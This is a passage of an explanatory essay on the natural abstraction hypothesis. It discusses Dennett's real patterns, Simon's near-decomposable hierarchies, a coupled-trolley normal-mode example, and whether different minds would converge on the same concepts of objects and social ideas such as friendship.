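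That reply depends on the observer's instruments, and in 2024 Wentworth agreed that observers with different senses could have different natural summaries. In the earlier example of a baker kneading dough, measuring to 40 binary digits instead of 20 would let her predict a raisin's horizontal position for 20 more rounds. During those rounds, she could use details that are useless to a less precise baker, but she would have to measure a million times as precisely.

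Wentworth also expected general intelligence to reduce the effect of interests on which summaries a mind learns. If the players of a game don't find out how to win until late in the game, they have reason to learn about many things early. Minds in that position should learn widely useful summaries and pick up others as they need them. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but they have built thermal cameras. This argument is a good reason to think general minds could learn each other's summaries, but a weaker reason to think they will use the same ones at any given time.

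A relativist has to explain why creatures as different as a mouse and a person both keep track of a cat. The likely answer is that they have similar senses and face similar tasks, but then a mind that shares neither might not agree with them.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between these two. He used pictures of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some of the dots wrong. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, one can instead send a short description of the bars and about 73 bits to identify the errors. If 25% are wrong, identifying the errors takes about 730 bits, which is still a saving. If half are wrong, there is no saving and no pattern left. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found it.

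Several patterns in the same data can be real at once. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. If Jones uses a simple pattern that is wrong a third of the time and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong 5% of the time, then on one-dollar bets at even odds, Jones gains an average of 33 cents per bet and Brown gains 90. But Jones makes more money overall if his simpler method lets him place three times as many bets. Which pattern is better therefore depends on how much calculation each requires, but anyone could make money using either.

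Brown's pattern only adds detail to Jones's, so this case is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Dennett argued that a deeper disagreement was possible. Two people might interpret a woman's beliefs and desires differently, predict her behaviour equally well overall, and still disagree about a crucial decision, with no further fact to show who had described her real beliefs. If such cases were common, minds could predict equally well without sharing summaries, but Dennett gave no evidence that they were.

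His test is also easy to pass. A description that mentions the bars in the left half of the picture and lists every dot in the right half saves bits too, but few people would count the left half as a separate pattern. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test, which requires that a short computer program can translate the physical system into the pattern. With a long enough codebook, someone could read a chess game into the flickering of a candle, but the codebook would contain the whole game. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* quotes Millhouse's warning that human pattern-finders are "on a hair-trigger", and gives a brain scan of a dead salmon as an example of a spurious result. A stricter test excludes patterns like these, but several others may still pass, and it can't be used to predict which of them a particular mind will use.

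### Systems that people may not notice

Most of the examples in this debate are systems that people already understand, which may make the world look easier to decompose than it is. Simon warned that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape observation, because people lack the memory and computing ability to analyse them. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because they miss the parts that are not. Since he expected evolution to favour hierarchies, he thought the first explanation was at least half the truth.

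Human memory may also make a system with many links between its parts seem like a neat hierarchy. Simon noted that people asked to draw a face usually start with the outline, then add the features, then the details of each feature. This kind of hierarchy has no place for relations between the details of different features, so people tend to lose that information.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose scientists explain 80% of the nearly decomposable systems they study and 4% of the others. If half of 1,000 systems are nearly decomposable, textbooks will contain 400 nearly decomposable systems and 20 others, so 95% of the examples will be nearly decomposable. If only a fifth of the systems are nearly decomposable, the figure is still 83%. Familiar examples are therefore poor evidence of how common such systems are. In a better survey, researchers would choose the systems before anyone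 had tried to explain them, and would count the ones that nobody managed to explain.

The doubts are greatest about societies. In *Simon on complexity* (2013), Daniel Little expected many complexity theorists to reject the idea that social processes commonly come from nearly decomposable hierarchies. A commentary published with a reprint of Simon's paper calls his assumption "a little optimistic", because links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

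### Two trolleys joined by a spring

Even a system that people understand completely can divide in more than one way. Imagine two identical trolleys on a straight track. A spring connects each trolley to the wall at its end, and a third spring, one and a half times as stiff, connects the trolleys to each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be how far each trolley is to the right of its resting position, and let k be the stiffness of an outer spring divided by the mass of a trolley. Without friction, their accelerations are

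a₁ = −2.5k x₁ + 1.5k x₂

a₂ = 1.5k x₁ − 2.5k x₂

Each trolley's acceleration depends heavily on the position of the other. But adding the two equations shows that the sum s = x₁ + x₂ has an acceleration of −ks, and subtracting them shows that the difference d = x₁ − x₂ has an acceleration of −4kd. Physicists call s and d the normal modes of the system. Each oscillates independently of the other, and d has twice the frequency of s.

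Suppose s takes two seconds to complete a swing. After one second, s has changed sign, while d has completed a full swing and returned to its original value. The first trolley's position, (s + d)/2, has therefore become (−s + d)/2, which equals −x₂. Similarly, the second trolley's position has become −x₁. If the first trolley starts 1 centimetre to the right and the second at its resting position, with neither moving, then one second later the first is at rest in its resting position and the second is 1 centimetre to the left.

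The trolleys interact about as strongly as they could when described by their positions, because each one's state after one second depends only on the other's present state. The same motion can also be described by its modes, which are two separate systems that don't interact, and this description gives exactly the same predictions.

Philosophers of science have studied the general form of this problem. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (2007), considered how causal reasoning changes when a different but equivalent set of variables describes the same system. Eberhardt, in *Green and grue causal variables* (2016), extended Spirtes's result to linear models in general and noted that the result suggests there is no "correct" set of causal variables.

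The trolleys are a problem for defining the parts of the world by weak interaction alone. The modes are better parts than the trolleys by that standard, but nearly everyone who looks at the track sees two trolleys.

### What favours ordinary objects

Each trolley is in one place, while each mode is spread over both trolleys. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a similar problem in their review of Wentworth's work. Suppose two particles are always both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the two positions share information. If we describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the two numbers may share none. The summaries that Wentworth's definitions pick out therefore depend on the variables we start from, and his theorems do not specify how to choose those variables.

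Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one choice of variables, because influences pass only between neighbouring regions. It would make no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses would not normally mix them either. He thought this was enough for different minds to converge, and that the remaining freedom in describing each patch would not affect the result.

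The reviewers were tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable even though it mixes all the particles. Many small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to a change that involves the whole system. In an everyday example, a guitar string's notes come from modes spread along the whole string. The ear separates sounds by frequency, so a listener easily notices modes that are hard to see.

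Locality also doesn't determine where one object ends and the next begins, because a patch of space may contain half a trolley. Robustness helps here, since a trolley is rigid and anyone who sees only one corner of it can work out where the rest is. Each trolley's position is therefore a redund over its pieces, but the sum of the two positions is not, because no single piece of either trolley reveals it. This argument also needs locality, as it starts by dividing the trolleys into pieces by location.

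Noise can also be a reason to describe the system as two trolleys rather than two modes. If random bumps in the track jolt the trolleys independently, but jolt the first twice as hard as the second, the jolts to the modes s and d have a correlation of 0.6, so the modes no longer change independently. If the bumps are equally strong for both trolleys, the jolts to s and d are uncorrelated, and noise gives no reason to prefer either description.

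The modes are also less stable when the system changes. If a load doubles the second trolley's mass, the combinations that move independently become roughly x₁ + 2.5x₂ and x₁ − 0.8x₂. Friction in the wheels of only one trolley makes the original modes affect each other. An observer who expects to see trolleys in many arrangements does better to track the trolleys and calculate the modes when needed.

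Describing the trolleys separately is often more useful for interventions as well, as it was for the two insulated rooms, because a push on one trolley affects both modes. But the modes are more useful to someone who can only shake the whole track, because shaking affects both trolleys equally and so, measured relative to the track, changes s and leaves d alone. For a similar reason, engineers designing buildings to withstand earthquakes often analyse the buildings in terms of modes.

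The result of an intervention test therefore depends on what the observer can do. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) point out in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model makes predictions about the real world only once someone has decided which actions count as which interventions. Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that whether an intervention is well defined depends partly on the effect of interest, so the observer's interests matter too.

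Interventions can still rule out poor summaries. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. In its simplified account, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so two diets could raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on that risk. Anyone trying to prevent heart disease would have to stop treating the total as a single cause, whatever their senses or training.

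Together, these tests favour trolleys for observers who see and act in one place at a time and who meet the same objects in many arrangements. Nearly all animals and robots are like this, so we should expect them to agree about trolleys. Their agreement would depend both on the world and on how they sense and act. A mind that received only vibration frequencies would be more likely to start with the modes.

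Such a mind might still be easy to understand. Converting modes into positions takes one addition, one subtraction and two halvings. Some conversions are harder. Wentworth completely agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner's criticism that his results ignore how a mind encodes its summaries, and said encoding had become his main area of work. One reader of the review added that the theory should consider which summaries a mind can learn with limited data and computation.

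### Diamonds and friendships

A diamond passes these tests easily. Its carbon atoms form the same lattice throughout, so one can infer the structure of the rest from a small piece, and strong bonds hold it together when someone moves it. Simon called it a very "flat" hierarchy because the crystal consists of an enormous number of atoms, with no intermediate parts. A jeweller and an engineer will agree about where a diamond ends even if they want it for different reasons.

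Locality is much less useful for identifying friendships. Simon suggested identifying social groups by who interacts with whom, not by who lives near whom, since people can interact strongly at a distance. But there are many ways to measure interaction. If we count conversations per week, two colleagues who dislike each other may seem closer than old friends who talk once a year. Asking whom each person would call in an emergency would give quite different results. There is still some structure to find, because people can have only a limited number of friends.

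Even authors sympathetic to the hypothesis expect less agreement about concepts like these. Wentworth said that a word probably has no natural abstraction behind it if people who use it keep confusing each other, and that social pressure makes some words bad abstractions, especially in politics. Ruthenis raised the possibility that people are too incoherent and philosophically confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite. If so, plans to find human values inside an AI system would have a serious problem, even if the system represented diamonds and trees exactly as people do.

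However, social concepts have a source of agreement that physical ones lack: people act on them. Ann may lend Bo her car because she considers him a friend. Anyone who wants to predict whether she will has a reason to learn what she means by friendship, even if they think it is a poor way to classify people. A very different mind could therefore learn human social concepts to predict human behaviour, without using them in its own decisions. If Ann and Bo mean different things by friendship, it would have to learn both meanings.
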